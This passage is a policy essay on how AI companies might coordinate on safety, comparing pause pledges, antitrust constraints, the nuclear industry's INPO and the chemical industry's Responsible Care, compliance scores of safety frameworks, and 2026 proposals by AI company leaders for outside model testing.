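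He also said that pausing is hard in practice because managers feel awkward about leaving people with nothing to do, staff worry about layoffs, and researchers who disagree can take what they know to a less careful company. A plan for a pause therefore has to include other work for staff. During its 2026 pauses, Anthropic moved engineers to security and safety teams. Nobody yet knows whether a company could keep its most ambitious researchers happy with such work for a year.

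### How the proposals are meant to work

A conditional pledge commits a company to something only if enough others commit to it too. Suppose the two companies in the earlier coordination game can sign a promise to pace that takes effect only if both sign. A company that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs, and 2 if the rival refuses and both keep racing. A company that refuses gets 2 whatever its rival does. Signing therefore never leaves a company worse off than refusing, since the pledge can't make it pace alone and get 0.

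If racing alone is worth 5, each company gains by signing and then cheating, so the pledge still needs inspections and some penalty. If all five companies must sign, one refusal can block an agreement, as Joliot's did in 1939. If four are enough, each company would prefer to be the one that stays out and races while the others hold back.

AI companies have mostly used conditions to loosen their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. A useful conditional pledge would say who has to join and what they must all do once they have joined, whereas a clause that lets a company proceed because a rival has done so sets off a race.

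Regular meetings between rivals might help leaders trust one another's promises. They can also embarrass a company that has fallen behind, spread new values and pass on practical know-how. Messages did more than bonuses in Brandts and Cooper's experiment, which is some reason to think talking can help. Six large AI developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. But companies will probably share a technique that saves money much more readily than one that delays a product.

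Protecting dissent lowers people's thresholds for objecting, but a written policy isn't enough. About five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, the rig's owner, Transocean, had outside reviewers survey the crew. The reviewers found the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. AI companies could ask their staff the same question every few months. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

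The growth model supports hiring for caution. Arnold advised founders to stay small until they had a good culture and a plan for preserving it as they grew. None of the leading companies has stayed small. They had commercial reasons to grow, and a company that stayed small might have no influence on the frontier.

Arnold also wanted AI companies to learn from high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their staff investigate a near miss as a failure rather than taking it as proof that the system worked. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. A hospital group in Iowa that copied these habits reported a large fall in serious safety events, but the change took about eight years, and Arnold wasn't sure he believed the figures.

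By late 2025, most AI companies had not written basic oversight structures into their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that seven of twelve companies' frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic's described something like an executive risk officer in detail. Nuclear plants and aircraft carriers also have external oversight, from a regulator or a navy, and it is unclear how many of their careful habits would survive without it.

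### Objections to relying on company leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and they reject any plan that needs the companies' consent. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if a plan fails when Sam Altman or the head of Google says no, "it is no plan at all". If Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, they expect that the company and Microsoft would resist and perhaps replace him. If he succeeded, they think another company or country would build the same thing.

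The claim about replacement is weaker for Anthropic, whose founders control the votes. But the point about competitors holds even if every leader's job is safe, because a global halt would need to bind companies that nobody has persuaded.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the executives are honest enough to make deals with. When pressed to name one to consult, they choose Demis Hassabis, with low confidence. He gave up the chief executive's job at Google DeepMind within about a year, which shows the risk of building a plan around one trusted leader who could leave at any time.

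Their own plan also depends on persuading a few heads of government, who may fear losing to China as much as chief executives fear losing to one another. But a government, once persuaded, can compel the companies in its territory, while a chief executive controls only one.

Company leaders also have a conflict of interest. They decide how much risk is acceptable, they profit from taking it, and other people bear most of the harm if they are wrong. Even a sincere leader with a fortune in company shares can find reasons to believe that the next model is safe enough.

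The public also cannot hold leaders to account for a private norm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, in ways some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could object or demand an explanation. Senator Kennedy made much the same complaint about the biologists at Asilomar. Even if the leaders agreed on an excellent norm, citizens who wanted a stricter one would have nowhere to appeal.

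Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay their products looks a lot like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering society had stopped its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

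The authorities have reason to be suspicious of safety pacts between AI companies. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. A safety pact could conceal a similar agreement.

The legal risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Anthropic can delay its own model without asking anyone, and companies can probably share findings about dangerous behaviour fairly safely. An agreement to limit the pace of development is much riskier. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do might attract regulators' attention, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated similar offers about prices as illegal invitations to collude. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, or ask Congress for an exemption, but both routes involve the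 government in an arrangement that was supposed to work without it.

### How two older industries policed themselves

The American nuclear industry is the best example of peer pressure that worked. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company licensed to operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the improvement that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The main reason, as the title suggests, was that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them.

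The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes INPO's own account of how it oversees nuclear plants. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant and give it a numerical rating. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, these inspections took place every 24 months and lasted five or six weeks. If a company ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive contacts the company and can bypass its chief executive to speak to the board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. The industry's insurer also receives the reports, so a bad rating can raise a company's premiums.

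The inspectors promise confidentiality so that staff will talk frankly. But if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and the company doesn't report it, INPO must make sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. By 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The results look good. The typical plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could, and the country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. INPO has an interest in presenting the results favorably, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from peer pressure. Still, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

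The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and in 1989 its American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. All of its roughly 180 members had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered companies' procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a company for falling short.

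King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used public records of chemical releases from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

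Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared companies only with their own earlier records, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, but the faster cuts after 1990 came from non-members.

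King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performance, because outsiders couldn't easily tell which members were making an effort. A careless company got the same good name as a careful one. The companies had joined together to protect the industry's reputation, which an association can do by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly than nonmembers, which would make them look worse than they were.

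The industry later introduced outside inspections and a way to discipline members. King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these changes seem to have helped. The industry had made the changes in response to his research, so he was partly judging the effects of his own work. He lists penalties as the most important condition for self-regulation, followed by impartial checks.

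| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Inspectors, including staff of other companies | Each company itself | Mostly the company itself, with some invited outsiders |
| Penalty for failure | Pressure on the board, higher premiums, suspension | Expulsion on paper | Mostly bad publicity |
| Competition between members | Limited | Strong | Very strong |
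| Regulator for the same risks | Yes, with power to close a plant | Partly | Only beginning |

AI companies lack most of what helped INPO. Regulated utilities seldom compete for one another's customers, so a manager can explain a mistake to another company without losing business. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so an accident at one might send customers to the other. One company's accident threatens the others only if the public or the government holds them all responsible. That began to happen in the summer of 2026, when attacks by a few companies' models led politicians to consider stopping the whole industry.

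### Whether AI companies kept their promises

Three assessments from 2025 and 2026 give scores, though they measure different things.

| Assessment | What it scored | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept eight promises to the White House | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | What 12 companies' safety frameworks commit them to | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
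| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

The first concerns promises that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), with an average of 17% and a score of zero for 11 of the 16 companies.

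These figures somewhat understate compliance. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero, and Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. But some questions were easy. A company could score for supporting safety research or education that it would have paid for anyway, so even a high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all 60% or above. That fits the theory that meetings between rivals spread good practice. But they were also large companies with many staff to write public reports, and most were among the first to sign, so they may have been more willing from the start.

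Compliance with the Seoul promises was similar. Of the 20 companies that signed, 12 had published a framework by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored those 12 against 65 criteria drawn from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which means much higher scores are possible without inventing new practices.

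Low scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry, but the frameworks' vague wording is harder to excuse. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" pausing, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk against what competitors have already released, so every company could get a little worse and still meet its own standard. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company could act better or worse than its framework.

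The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, so the index is a form of social design as well as a measurement. Its seven reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before that year's pauses. On a scale where 4 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company scored higher than a C− for its plans to prevent existential disasters.

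Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has campaigned for strong action against AI risk for years and that several of its reviewers share its views. The French company Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and adapt their models. These are good reasons to doubt the exact grades, but they don't affect the finding about withdrawn pause promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions.

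Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies. His evidence was that five of the nine companies had answered its survey, though few had wanted to at first. The four that didn't reply were Alibaba and the three with the worst grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Reputational pressure seems to work best on companies that already want to look safe.

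### How law and norms affect each other

Law can strengthen a norm by punishing companies that ignore it. In the US nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can rely on persuasion because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can step in if persuasion fails. The two also save each other work, since the NRC uses data that INPO collects and relies on INPO to oversee some training.

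A strong norm can also become an excuse for weaker regulation. Under pressure from the White House, the NRC planned to reduce its inspections, and Nieh justified this partly by calling the industry's safety culture extremely robust. But new companies were entering the industry without having joined that culture. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some said it was too early to commit. If the NRC relaxes its rules because of how established companies behave, it will also relax them for newcomers who may behave differently.

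The offshore oil industry shows how long companies can resist even a modest version of INPO. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought the industry would never reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight. It also recommended an independent safety body that did no lobbying. Six years after the disaster, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) was still urging the industry to set one up.

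Law can also weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting. Once they could pay for the extra time, they were late about twice as often, and this continued after the fines ended.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, carries a similar risk. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. In March 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $1 million every half hour, so a company like that could treat the fine as an ordinary expense. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer, because a vague commitment is harder to violate. A minimum standard for all companies would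 remove that incentive, but legislators would have to decide what the standard should be.

By the summer of 2026, the leaders of three of the companies were themselves calling for legislation. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had each published a proposal that involved outside tests of the most powerful models, but they disagreed about who should have the final say.

Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that failed. Hassabis prefers something like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The industry would pay for it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become compulsory.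 Altman bases his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An international forum led by the United States would certify companies and countries, and those that refused could lose access to frontier models and markets.

Amodei had earlier supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents. He says he changed his mind because the risks are now clear enough for a law to target them, which removes one of the main arguments for relying on persuasion.

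The leaders might still shape the rules to suit themselves. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with policy experts, who mostly worried that companies would get weak rules or none. In 15 of the interviews, the experts mentioned companies' influence over which subjects governments discuss. Critics of the 2026 proposals instead fear that strict certification would benefit the three richest companies, which can afford the lawyers, and shut out smaller ones. Both could happen if the rules were expensive to follow but did not restrict what the large companies most wanted to do.

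Hassabis's proposal is the closest of the three to INPO, because an industry body would do the detailed work with the backing of a federal agency. It could start soon because participation would be voluntary at first, but a company could disregard a result it disliked until the reviews became compulsory. Amodei's proposed agency could block dangerous models from the day it began work, but Congress would have to act first.
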